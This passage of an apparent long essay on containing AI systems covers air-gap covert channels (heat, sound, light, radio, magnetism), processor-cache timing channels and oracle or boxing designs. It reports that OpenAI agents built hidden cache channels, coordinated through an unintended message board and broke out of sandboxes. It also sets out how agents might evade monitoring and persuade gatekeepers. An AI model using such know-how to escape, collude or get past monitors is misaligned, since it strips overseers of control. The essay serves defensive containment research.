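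OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, and paused training with tools on its most capable models until it had fixed the gap. Sydney Von Arx, who had found Anthropic's disclosures insufficient, asked whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or just fix the gap and restart training. She had good reason to ask, because the early July repairs had closed the known holes in the package service but left it connected to the internet.

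## Signals that cross a gap without a network

The AI agents that escaped in 2026 did so through networks that their owners had never physically disconnected. An air gap would have removed those routes. But an air-gapped computer still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and a program can vary these to send a message to a nearby device.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2026, while discussing the attack on Hugging Face, that models on air-gapped computers might still communicate, for example through heat. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, accepted the physics but thought there were more realistic threats to deal with first. Dellinger is right about heat, because researchers have measured how little information it can carry. But other signals carry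 data many thousands of times faster, and the fastest pass between programs that share a processor.

All these methods work in roughly the same way. A program on the isolated computer varies something physical that it controls, such as how hard the processor works, to encode ones and zeros. A nearby receiver measures the changes and turns them back into data. If the receiver is a phone or a connected computer, it can then send the data over the internet. A firewall can't block the signal between the isolated computer and the receiver because that signal doesn't travel over a network. The program often needs no special permission, since any program is allowed to work the processor hard.

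### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

Governments first worried about machines that leak information by accident. TEMPEST is the US government's code name for its work on stray emissions that reveal what equipment is processing. The problem came to light during the Second World War, when a Bell Laboratories engineer noticed that each time a cipher machine advanced a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory. According to *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified NSA history, Bell's engineers then recorded an army cipher centre's signals for an hour from a building about 80 feet away. A few hours later they had recovered about three-quarters of the secret text.

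The public learned of such attacks in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that he could reproduce the picture on an unmodified computer screen from tens of metres away with about $15 worth of equipment.

In a covert channel, a program inside the machine creates emissions on purpose. The NSA had a separate code name, TEAPOT, for deliberate emissions. An eavesdropper who relies on accidental leaks gets only what the machine happens to be processing, while a program can search the disk for the most valuable secret and send it. But a covert channel closes when the program is removed, and a badly shielded cable keeps leaking no matter what software the owner installs.

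AI hardware can also leak information by accident. ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* describes GATEBLEED, a flaw that a North Carolina State University team found in AI accelerators (circuits that speed up the calculations AI models need). These circuits save energy by powering down the parts they aren't using. The team found that the pattern of activity differed measurably depending on whether the model had been trained on the data it was processing. A program on the same server could therefore work out, without special permissions, whether a particular document was in the training set.

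The team tested only one accelerator, which Intel builds into a server processor, but many manufacturers save power in a similar way. A software update can't easily fix the flaw. The researchers expect that new chip designs could take years and that a temporary fix in the operating system would make the machine slower and less efficient. GATEBLEED doesn't carry data across an air gap by itself, because the attacker's program has to run on the server and still needs a way to send out what it finds.

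### Radio, magnetism, sound, light and heat

Any wire carrying a changing current acts as a small aerial. In AirHopper (2014), researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used software to control the signal in a computer's screen cable so that the cable gave off FM radio waves. A phone seven metres away received up to 60 bytes a second. The phone needed a working FM radio, which many newer phones lack. The following year the same group produced a signal at mobile-phone frequencies by controlling how the computer used its memory, and picked it up with a basic phone. Some secure sites ban smartphones but allow basic phones, assuming they can't do much harm.

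Magnetic signals carry data more slowly and don't travel as far, but they can get through shielding that stops radio. In ODINI (2018), the program varied the load on the processor, which changed the current it drew and therefore the magnetic field around it. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, does little against slowly changing magnetic fields, which is why a compass still works inside one. A dedicated magnetic sensor received up to 40 bits a second at a distance of 1 to 1.5 metres. With the compass chip in an ordinary phone, the range fell to about 12.5 centimetres.

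Data can cross an air gap as sound if one device has a speaker and the other has a microphone. In 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz sent 20 bits a second between laptops 19.7 metres apart, at pitches too high for most adults to hear. They also relayed messages through a chain of laptops to reach much farther. In *SmartAttack* (2025), Guri used a smartwatch as the receiver. A watch receives sound less well than a phone because its microphone is weaker, the wrist keeps moving, and the wearer's body absorbs some of the sound. But its owner wears it all day, often within a metre of the keyboard, and may not think of it as a recording device. The watch can forward the data it receives over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

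Many secure sites remove speakers to stop data leaking out as sound, but computers make other noises. Fansmitter (2016) varied the speed of the cooling fans, and a phone up to eight metres away picked up the change in their sound. The rate was only 900 bits an hour because fans take time to change speed. Another program used the noise of a hard disk's moving arm, which carried about two metres. POWER-SUPPLaY (2020) varied the load on the computer's power supply, making it vibrate and give off a faint sound. This method reached 50 bits a second at up to five metres.

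Light is the fastest of these signals. LED-it-GO (2017) used the small LED that flickers when a computer reads its hard disk, and reached up to 4,000 bits a second with a light sensor as the receiver. People in the room expect the LED to flicker and can't see changes that fast. An ordinary camera can't record them either, so it receives far fewer bits a second. The receiver also needs a clear view of the LED, and LED-it-GO demonstrated one from a drone outside a window.

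In BitWhisper (2015), the experiment behind Brown's example, one computer heated itself by running a heavy workload, and the one next to it measured the change with the temperature sensors built into its motherboard. Both computers could send and receive without added equipment. But metal and air warm up and cool down slowly, so the best rate was eight bits an hour, at distances of up to 40 centimetres. Computers sometimes stand that close together, for instance on the desk of someone who uses one for the internet and the other for secret work.

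| Study | Signal | Receiver | Highest rate | Range | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper (2014) | Radio from a screen cable | Phone with FM radio | 480 bits a second | 7 m | 0.5 seconds |
| ODINI (2018) | Magnetic field of the processor | Magnetic sensor | 40 bits a second | 1–1.5 m | 6 seconds |
| Fansmitter (2016) | Fan noise | Phone | 900 bits an hour | 8 m | 17 minutes |
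| POWER-SUPPLaY (2020) | Noise from the power supply | Phone | 50 bits a second | 5 m | 5 seconds |
| SmartAttack (2025) | High-pitched sound from a speaker | Smartwatch | 50 bits a second | 6 m or more | 5 seconds |
| LED-it-GO (2017) | Disk-activity lamp | Light sensor | 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight | 0.06 seconds |
| BitWhisper (2015) | Heat | Neighbouring computer | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 32 hours |

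These are the best results in each study, and the highest rate isn't always achieved at the longest range. A signal weakens with distance, so the sender usually has to transmit more slowly to reach a receiver farther away.

### What can leak in a reasonable time

The last column of the table shows the transmission time, which is the size of the secret divided by the rate. Even heat can carry a 256-bit encryption key in 32 hours, and at 50 bits a second it takes about five seconds. Real channels introduce errors, so the sender has to repeat or pad the message to let the receiver correct them. Tripling the length of the message would raise the five seconds to 15, which is still too short to protect the key.

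Model weights, by contrast, would take far too long to send over these channels. A terabyte would take about 250 years at 1,000 bits a second, 63 years at LED-it-GO's top speed and more than 100 million years at BitWhisper's. The twofold or tenfold improvements researchers usually make wouldn't change this much.

But a small model with a billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up only 500 megabytes, which LED-it-GO could transmit in about 12 days at its best rate. Someone would have to keep a sensor pointed at the LED for all that time without being noticed, which is difficult but not impossible.

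The calculation for a large model also assumes a single sender. If 1,000 machines each sent a different part of the weights at 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take about three months. They would need 1,000 receivers, or a few that could tell 1,000 overlapping signals apart in a noisy hall. Most owners can ignore something this unlikely, but it means the protection comes partly from the difficulty of receiving the data, not just its size.

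A more practical worry is that leaking a small secret can give access to a much larger one. Suppose a developer keeps an encrypted backup of its model's weights at another site, and a thief has copied it. The thief can't use the copy without the key, but a program that leaks the key from the isolated machine gives the thief the whole model in a few seconds. The developer can guard against this by keeping keys in separate hardware that uses them but never reveals them to other programs.

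The same arithmetic applies to Brown's worry about AI models that communicate through heat. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if each had been a message of only 100 characters, at eight bits a character, the total would have been 56 million bits, which would take about 800 years to send at BitWhisper's best rate. Two models couldn't run anything like a message board this way, though they could communicate a single yes or no if they had agreed beforehand what it meant.

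### Signals sent inwards

A command can be much shorter than a stolen document, so a slow channel is more useful for sending instructions in than for getting documents out. In 2017 Ben Nassi, Adi Shamir and Yuval Elovici showed that an office scanner could receive such instructions. If someone leaves a flatbed scanner's lid partly open, light from outside the building can reach the glass. The researchers varied the light to encode a message, which malware already on the organisation's network read from the scanned image. The method worked with a laser up to 900 metres away, a laser on a drone, and a smart bulb inside the office that they had hijacked from outside.

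The attack has a long range, but it works only if the malware is already installed and starts a scan at the right moment, with the scanner's lid open and a clear path for the light. Closing the lid or moving the scanner away from the window stops it.

Other researchers have sent signals across air gaps using air conditioning and security cameras, many of which can see infrared light that people can't. Building managers often connect air conditioning to the internet to control it remotely. An intruder who got into that system could send a message by raising and lowering the temperature of a room, and every infected computer in the room could read it at once with its own sensors.

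An inward signal would matter most for sabotage, because it lets an attacker choose when the malware acts. Stuxnet had to carry all its instructions, but malware that could receive a short command might wait for months. An inward signal matters less for an AI system in training, because the developer already brings in huge amounts of text, and planting a short instruction in that text is much easier than aiming a laser at a scanner.

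### Laboratory results and real attacks

All seven studies in the table come from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University. Their measurements are useful, and Hanspach and Goetz independently confirm that sound works, but the researchers chose the test conditions and knew where the receiver was and when it was listening. A real attacker would first have to infect the isolated computer, probably with a removable drive, and then infect or plant a receiver close enough to pick up the signal. Guri states both requirements for the smartwatch. The experiments show that a leak is possible once these requirements are met, but they provide very little evidence of how often attackers meet them.

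Nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack in which ordinary software crossed an air gap with a physical signal. ESET found none among the 17 malware frameworks it studied. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware he called BadBIOS, which he believed passed data between his laptops using high-pitched sound. Other researchers showed that the method could work, but none confirmed that his machines had used it.

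Spies have used hidden hardware to send data by radio. In 1984 the NSA found bugs in typewriters at American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. The bugs measured small magnetic changes as the typing mechanism moved, and sent the keystrokes out by radio. An NSA catalogue that leaked in 2013 lists Cottonmouth, a USB plug containing a hidden radio, for communicating with software on an air-gapped computer. A purpose-built transmitter is faster and more reliable than a fan or a disk-activity light, so an attacker who can get hardware into the building has little reason to use either.

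The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried. These signals leave nothing in a network log, and an intelligence agency that used one successfully wouldn't announce it. But the same attackers have repeatedly been caught using removable drives, which carry far more data and don't need a receiver in the room, so they have probably seldom tried these signals.

In the laboratory studies, the hardest step is getting a hostile program onto the isolated machine. A developer who runs a capable AI agent on that machine has already installed something that can write and run its own programs. But the agent still needs a receiver to pick up its signals, and from behind the gap it can't infect a visitor's watch or arrange for a drone outside the window. It would need help from a person or another program outside, and a person willing to help could more simply carry a storage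 drive out.

### Distance, shielding, removed parts and noise

The cheapest defence is to keep receivers out with a rule that staff and visitors leave their electronic devices at the door. This removes the phones that most of these experiments relied on, and SmartAttack shows that the rule should also cover watches. The rule works against every kind of signal, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on people obeying it, so some sites also search for devices.

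Signals weaken with distance, so keeping receivers farther away helps. Guri gives the maximum range at which a receiver can detect a signal as d ≈ (P/M)^(1/β), where P is the signal's power, M is the weakest signal the receiver can detect, and β depends on the surroundings. In open space β is about 2, so doubling the range takes four times the power. A shield that lets through only a hundredth of the power would cut the range to a tenth, for example from six metres to 60 centimetres.

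Organisations have sometimes underestimated how far away a machine's signals can be picked up. After the wartime discovery at Bell, the company proposed enclosing the cipher machine, but the enclosure made it hard to use and maintain. The army instead advised commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around their communications centres. That area extended only about 50 feet from the middle, although Bell's engineers had picked up the signals from 80 feet away.

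Shielding that blocks one kind of signal may let another through. A metal room stops radio waves but not ODINI's magnetic signal, and a window lets out light. Special alloys can reduce magnetic fields, but they are heavy and expensive. Every door and cable is a possible weak point, so the owner has to test the room after building it and again after any alteration.

Removing parts works well when the owner can do without them. Taking out the speakers stops the smartwatch attack, covering the disk activity light with tape stops LED-it-GO, and a solid-state disk has no noisy moving arm. Liquid cooling can replace some fans. But POWER-SUPPLaY used the power supply, which every computer needs, and the researchers chose it because secure sites had been removing the other parts.

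An owner can also add noise, for example by playing sound in the room or running meaningless calculations that vary the processor's load. Noise slows a channel without closing it. If the noise becomes twice as strong, the sender can repeat each bit four times so that the noise averages out, which cuts the rate to a quarter. A key that took five seconds to send would then take 20. Noise therefore works well for large files, which the channel's low speed already protects, but poorly for keys. The extra calculations also use electricity and processor time.

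Software can look for the unusual patterns of activity a sender must create. This is hard on any busy computer, where ordinary programs also start and stop, and probably harder during AI training, which uses the hardware heavily and unevenly for weeks.

### Programs that share a processor

Distance or a metal wall can't separate two programs running on the same processor. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), written when many customers shared one large computer. He imagined a customer who runs another person's program on private data and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to that person.

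Lampson listed ways a program might leak a customer's data. It could write the data to a file or send it in a message. More subtly, it could hide a few bits in the customer's bill by adjusting the amount. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, which would speed up or slow down another program running at the same time, and that program could measure the change. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because the load on the system was never meant to carry information.

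Lampson then considered how to confine such a program. It could be forbidden to call any other program, but then it could do very little. If it may call others, each of them must be either trustworthy or confined in the same way. OpenAI broke this rule in 2026 when it let its sandboxes contact a package service that had its own internet connection. For covert channels, Lampson suggested making the program's use of the computer follow a pattern fixed in advance, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless work. He admitted that this could be inefficient, and that a customer willing to accept a small leak might do better to limit its rate.

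One program can send a message to another by varying the load on a processor, disk or memory cache that they share, much as someone in a shower can tell from the water pressure when a neighbour on the same supply turns on a tap. The receiver waits slightly longer for its turn when the sender uses the shared part heavily than when the sender leaves it alone, and it needs only a clock to detect the difference. Engineers call this a timing channel, and it exists wherever two programs compete for something and at least one of them can measure the delay.

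In 1985 the US Department of Defense set numerical limits for Lampson's compromise in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It considered a covert channel of less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings, and anything above 100 bits a second high. Those limits are reasonable for documents but much too loose for modern keys, because at one bit a second a page of 2,000 characters would take more than four hours to leak and a key would take a little over four minutes.

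Cloud computing made this a commercial problem, because strangers now rent virtual machines that may run on the same processor. In *Hello from the Other Side*, Clémentine Maurice and colleagues (2017) built a channel between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud through the processor's cache. They reported more than 45 kilobytes a second without errors, about 90 times as fast as LED-it-GO. At that rate, sending a key takes less than a thousandth of a second, and sending a terabyte of weights takes about eight and a half months instead of centuries. The channel was also fast enough for a remote-login session, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. But the data only reaches another program on the same machine, which still needs a way to send it out.

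### OpenAI's processor-cache test

OpenAI tested whether AI agents could communicate without a network and published the results in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October 2026. It placed agents in separate small virtual machines on shared computers and asked them to exchange made-up secrets. The agents had no network connection to each other and no shared files they could write to, but they exchanged the secrets by agreeing on a code and signalling through the processor's cache.

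The cache was one of four channels. In another, according to Tom's Hardware, one agent alternated between writing heavily to shared storage and leaving it idle, while the other timed the difference. A third used competition for processor time between programs in the same container (a lighter kind of sandbox). The fourth was in the software that served stored web pages to the agents. That software kept a shared store of the certificates that prove a website's identity, and the agents signaled to one another through it. This channel doesn't depend on the chip, so moving the agents to separate computers wouldn't close it if they still used the same store. It is more like the message board that agents made out of the package service.

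OpenAI's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, calls what the agents found "hardware side-channels for communication between agents". The usual term is covert channels, and the difference between a side channel and a covert channel affects how worried an owner should be. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor attacks made public in 2018, also timed the cache, but they could read secrets from a program that wasn't cooperating. The channel in OpenAI's test works only if both sides take part, so an agent couldn't use it to steal from another agent that wasn't cooperating.

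OpenAI made the test easier for the attackers by giving the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses, as well as hints in most of the communication tests. This is a sensible way to test a barrier, since one that holds under these conditions should also hold when attackers have less help. Even with this help, most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit. Researchers already knew that the cache could carry messages between virtual machines. OpenAI showed that its agents could build such a channel themselves when asked, including working out the code, which until recently took a specialist.

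Cooperation between two agents is plausible, since about 1,200 agents used a message board in July that OpenAI had not intended to provide. Tom's Hardware describes another possibility, in which an attacker takes over one agent through prompt injection and rents space for a receiving program on the same cloud server. The agent could then pass data to the receiver without producing any network traffic for the owner to monitor. The attacker would first have to get the receiver onto the right machine among the many that a cloud company runs.

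The surest defence against the cache channel is to give every agent its own computer, but this would be very expensive for a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If 50 agents normally share a machine, 20,000 agents need 400 machines, and separating them would take 20,000 machines. A cheaper option is to let agents share a machine only if they are allowed to see the same information. This helps to protect secrets, but it doesn't stop the agents from coordinating.

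Assigning agents to machines at random doesn't keep potential partners apart when many agents are willing to cooperate. Two particular agents would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a machine. But if 1,200 of the 20,000 agents (6%) are willing, an agent with 49 neighbours has a 1 − 0.94^49 chance, about 95%, of having at least one willing partner on its machine.

A developer can also divide the cache so that each virtual machine has its own part, but this makes the cache less efficient for all of them. Or the developer can deny the agents access to precise clocks, which the receiver needs to measure short delays. However, a program can often make a rough clock by counting, and some legitimate tasks need accurate timing.

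OpenAI fixed some of the flaws that its agents found in virtual machines, but such fixes can't remove a timing channel, because the sharing itself creates it. The company therefore added checks to its monitoring for signs that models are trying to collaborate, as Engadget reports. These checks are reasonable because two agents have to agree on a code and write programs to send and receive it. A monitor that reads their reasoning and commands may notice this even if it can't detect the signal. The checks would be less reliable against agents that had picked up a shared code during training, since they wouldn't need to discuss it. OpenAI's continuing tests of its defences include attempts to communicate between agents that it means to keep apart, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

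## What leaves through the people who read the output

Even if an owner removes every cable, bans every drive and shields the room, someone still has to read the isolated system's output and act on it, because otherwise there is no reason to run it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle, or question-answering AI, is perfectly contained, and point out that it can still affect the world through its answers.

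The system might persuade its keeper, the person who controls its isolation, to connect it to a network. Or it might supply advice, code or a design that does something the keeper doesn't understand, in which case it doesn't need a connection. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with Alice, the only person an AI is allowed to talk to. To build technology that no human could have designed, Alice has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand. She then serves as the AI's arms and legs, even if she would never let it out.

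An owner can greatly reduce the risk from persuasion by dividing the work. If Alice reads the answers but has no authority over the machine's connections, and the people with that authority never see the conversation, persuading Alice achieves little. Dividing the work doesn't help with the designs, because Alice's job is to carry them out.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a role-playing game for people who said that no words could make them release a boxed AI. He played the AI and a sceptic played the gatekeeper in a private online chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he kept the AI boxed. He played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released the AI.

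Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but can't offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money. The gatekeeper can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Some of the rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper can't consult colleagues, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary AI.

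In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

Nobody has published the transcripts of these games. Yudkowsky made secrecy a condition because he didn't want people to read the winning argument and decide that they would have resisted it. He has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". Without the transcripts, no one can check whether the gatekeepers took their role seriously or whether some training would have protected them.

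Other people's games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. To find out whether this was skill or luck, Tuxedage then played the AI in two more games for money and lost both. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player describes giving in.

All this is weak evidence about real gatekeepers. The players chose to take part, and at first Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. His first two gatekeepers risked only missing out on $10 or $20. Even if his five games had been a fair sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But the AI player was only a human with a couple of hours, and a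 real system might have neither limit.

The games are evidence against the claim they were meant to test. Russell and McFadzean were sure that nothing could persuade them, and they were wrong, so an employer shouldn't rely much on a gatekeeper's confidence that he can't be persuaded. But the games don't cover Alice's problem. Under the rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a device that would obviously free the AI hasn't lost, because he didn't knowingly release it. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a judge would look for such "Trojan Horse" gifts, but said he didn't have time to run it himself.

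### Persuasion compared with human experts

The evidence about persuasion in general is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

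Compared with the control group, the AI models moved opinion about 13 points towards the proposal. Randomly chosen online workers moved it 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI models.

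The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

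In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

The participants were online volunteers, not trained keepers. They had no instructions to resist, no colleague to consult and no rule that fixed their answer. A 13-point shift in someone's view of a policy is also very different from breaking a rule at work. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI, whereas a keeper would know. Knowing this may not help much, though, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

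A keeper could also be more vulnerable than a volunteer, because he might read the same system's answers every day for months and come to trust it. The study didn't test the effect of repeated conversations. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but less so about air gaps, because a keeper has to be persuaded only for as long as it takes to plug in a cable. A compulsory delay before anyone connects the machine might help by letting the effect fade, but the study doesn't show how much it fades within days.

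The experiment directly supports, to some extent, limiting the length and speed of the system's answers. These limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of an expert debater, who can still change people's minds.

### Answers the reader can't check

The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Someone who takes advice from an isolated system on an unfamiliar subject may do no better.

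Some answers can be checked without trusting the system that produced them. Finding the two prime factors of an enormous number can be beyond any present computer, but checking them takes a single multiplication. A computer can also check a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like trying to understand a machine built by aliens who had a strong reason to trick you, which is too pessimistic about answers of these kinds.

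Ordinary programs are much harder to check. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. If the program misbehaves on just one pair of numbers, tests will almost certainly miss it, and the tester has to find the fault by reading the code.

Such a program can do damage even if the AI has no connection. Once somebody copies the program to a connected computer, it can reach whatever that computer lets it reach. People have brought worms into isolated networks unknowingly, but they carry this program out on purpose, because the owner built the system to get useful programs. Designs for drugs and machines raise the same difficulty, and testing them can take years.

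### Narrowing the output

One proposal is to let the system say very little. An answer of n bits selects one of 2^n possible messages, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and less if the reader already had a good idea of the answer. If a reader was 99% sure it would be yes, it carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

A chemist might ask an isolated system for a new drug. If the system can write her a page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each, or 16,000 bits in total, it can choose among 2^16,000 pages, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Some of those pages describe excellent drugs. Others describe drugs with a harmful effect that appears only years later, or contain a moving argument for connecting the system to the internet.

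Restricting the system's replies removes useful answers along with dangerous ones. Suppose she instead gives it a list of 1,024 compounds she has already studied and lets it reply only with a number, which takes 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024). The system can no longer send her persuasive text or an unknown substance, but it also can't invent anything. If she picks one compound herself and asks only whether it will beat the existing treatment, she gets one bit and has to do nearly all the work.

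Armstrong and O'Rorke use the term "low-bandwidth oracle" for a system that can only choose from a list of answers its owner has permitted, none of which could lead to the system's release. If the owner can't judge every answer separately, he can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably, so he would have to set a very low limit.

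Short answers can also add up. The chemist could find the best of her 1,024 compounds with ten yes/no questions, each of which halves the list. A careless user could extract a whole program by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on. An owner therefore has to limit the total amount of information released over many questions as well as the size of each answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the owner needs a ten-bit answer but believes that only five-bit messages are sure to be safe. He asks one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 harmless messages, but together they make one of 1,024, some of which may be dangerous, and the oracles could cooperate to produce one of those. To prevent this, the owner can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, and reward each oracle only for its current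 answer, so that it gains nothing by influencing a later one. This works only if half an answer makes enough sense to check.

The timing of an answer can also carry information, as it does between programs that share a processor. If the system chooses when to reply and a reader could tell 1,024 moments apart, a yes/no answer can carry 11 bits instead of one. The owner should therefore release every answer on a fixed schedule.

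Even one bit of output, a yes or no, can do great harm if the question is important enough. A wrong answer to "Is this vaccine safe to give to everyone?" could harm millions of people. If the owner asks whether it is safe to connect the system to the internet and intends to follow the advice, a yes is enough to release it. Limiting the output this way protects readers from persuasion, but it also gives them no reasons to examine, which removes most of what they could use to catch a mistake.

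Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, still allows a wide range of answers but removes the reward for manipulating readers. It works for questions whose answers will eventually become known, such as the price of a share in three months. Most of the time, the owner shuts the oracle down with no reward and only then reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by trying to influence readers.

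The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the prediction stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's prediction and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by predicting the average value it expects F to have if nobody reads the prediction. F can turn out differently when people do read it. In a small simulation, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6, because the prediction encouraged investors and customers. The simulated oracle learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly but remained wrong about the public ones.

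This ingenious design covers only questions whose outcome a machine can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, the owner has to be ready to test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. The design also assumes that the system seeks exactly the reward its designers specified and understands how they award it. OpenAI's agents were mistaken about how their test was graded when they broke into Hugging Face. An oracle that made a similar mistake might try to manipulate its readers even though doing so would earn it no reward.

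### The argument from the halting problem

A program that inspected the system's output and blocked anything harmful would be simpler, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such program can be perfect. Their argument, first circulated in a 2016 preprint, rests on a result that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s.

Turing's result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a checker always got this right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping forever if it is "finishes". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker exists.

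Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine correctly whether running any given program on any given input would hurt people. For any program T and input I, we can then write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something that hurts people.

HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. Harm could determine whether HaltHarm reaches that step without running it, and the answer would also show whether T finishes. Harm could do the same for every other program and input. Turing proved that nothing can determine whether every program finishes on every input, so Harm can't exist.

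Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine's actions if they would harm people and allowing them if not. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including harmful ones, and conclude that no single procedure can contain it in every case.

The mathematics is sound, but it isn't specific to superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 he showed that, for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no general procedure can decide whether a given program has it. The same limit applies to the programs on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people use their phones every day without proof that the phones are safe, but doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for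 a superintelligence.

### What the proof leaves possible

The proof rules out perfect prediction over all possible programs, but cutting a cable requires no prediction. Cutting the cable stops harmless messages along with harmful ones, and it fails the definition of containment only because that definition requires the owner to let harmless programs act. The proof itself depends on isolation, since HaltHarm can run any program T safely only because T has no contact with the outside world.

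An owner can also refuse to run anything he hasn't verified. Suppose an isolated system writes 1,000 programs, and a checker proves that 50 are harmless but can't decide about the other 950. If the owner runs the 50 and deletes the rest, he may throw away 900 good programs, but he doesn't run a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that in practice we must accept some rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but the owner can arrange for the errors to be needless refusals.

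The guarantee covers only what its definition of harm includes. A proof that a program never opens a network connection doesn't rule out a signal through the processor's cache. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, someone could therefore follow a real program until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is little help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

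Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building models from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that the model always stops. Such models exist mathematically, but that doesn't show that any would be as useful as current language models, which developers train rather than assemble from proven parts.

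Alfonseca and colleagues raise a similar objection. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program does what it should, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted in that way. Haider makes the broader claim that complete control is unattainable, citing the halting problem among other results, but defines complete control as being able to fully predict the AI's actions and having it always meet safety requirements. An owner doesn't need full predictability if the machine has few ways to act.

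The objection is strong for the AI itself but weaker for its output. An owner who can't verify the system can still require it to write programs in a restricted language in which every program finishes and none can open a network connection. A checker can confirm both properties without anyone having to understand how the program works. No comparable language exists for medical advice or economic policy, so the owner has to rely on reviewers who may be much less expert in the subject than the system.

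## What isolation costs and how developers now train offline

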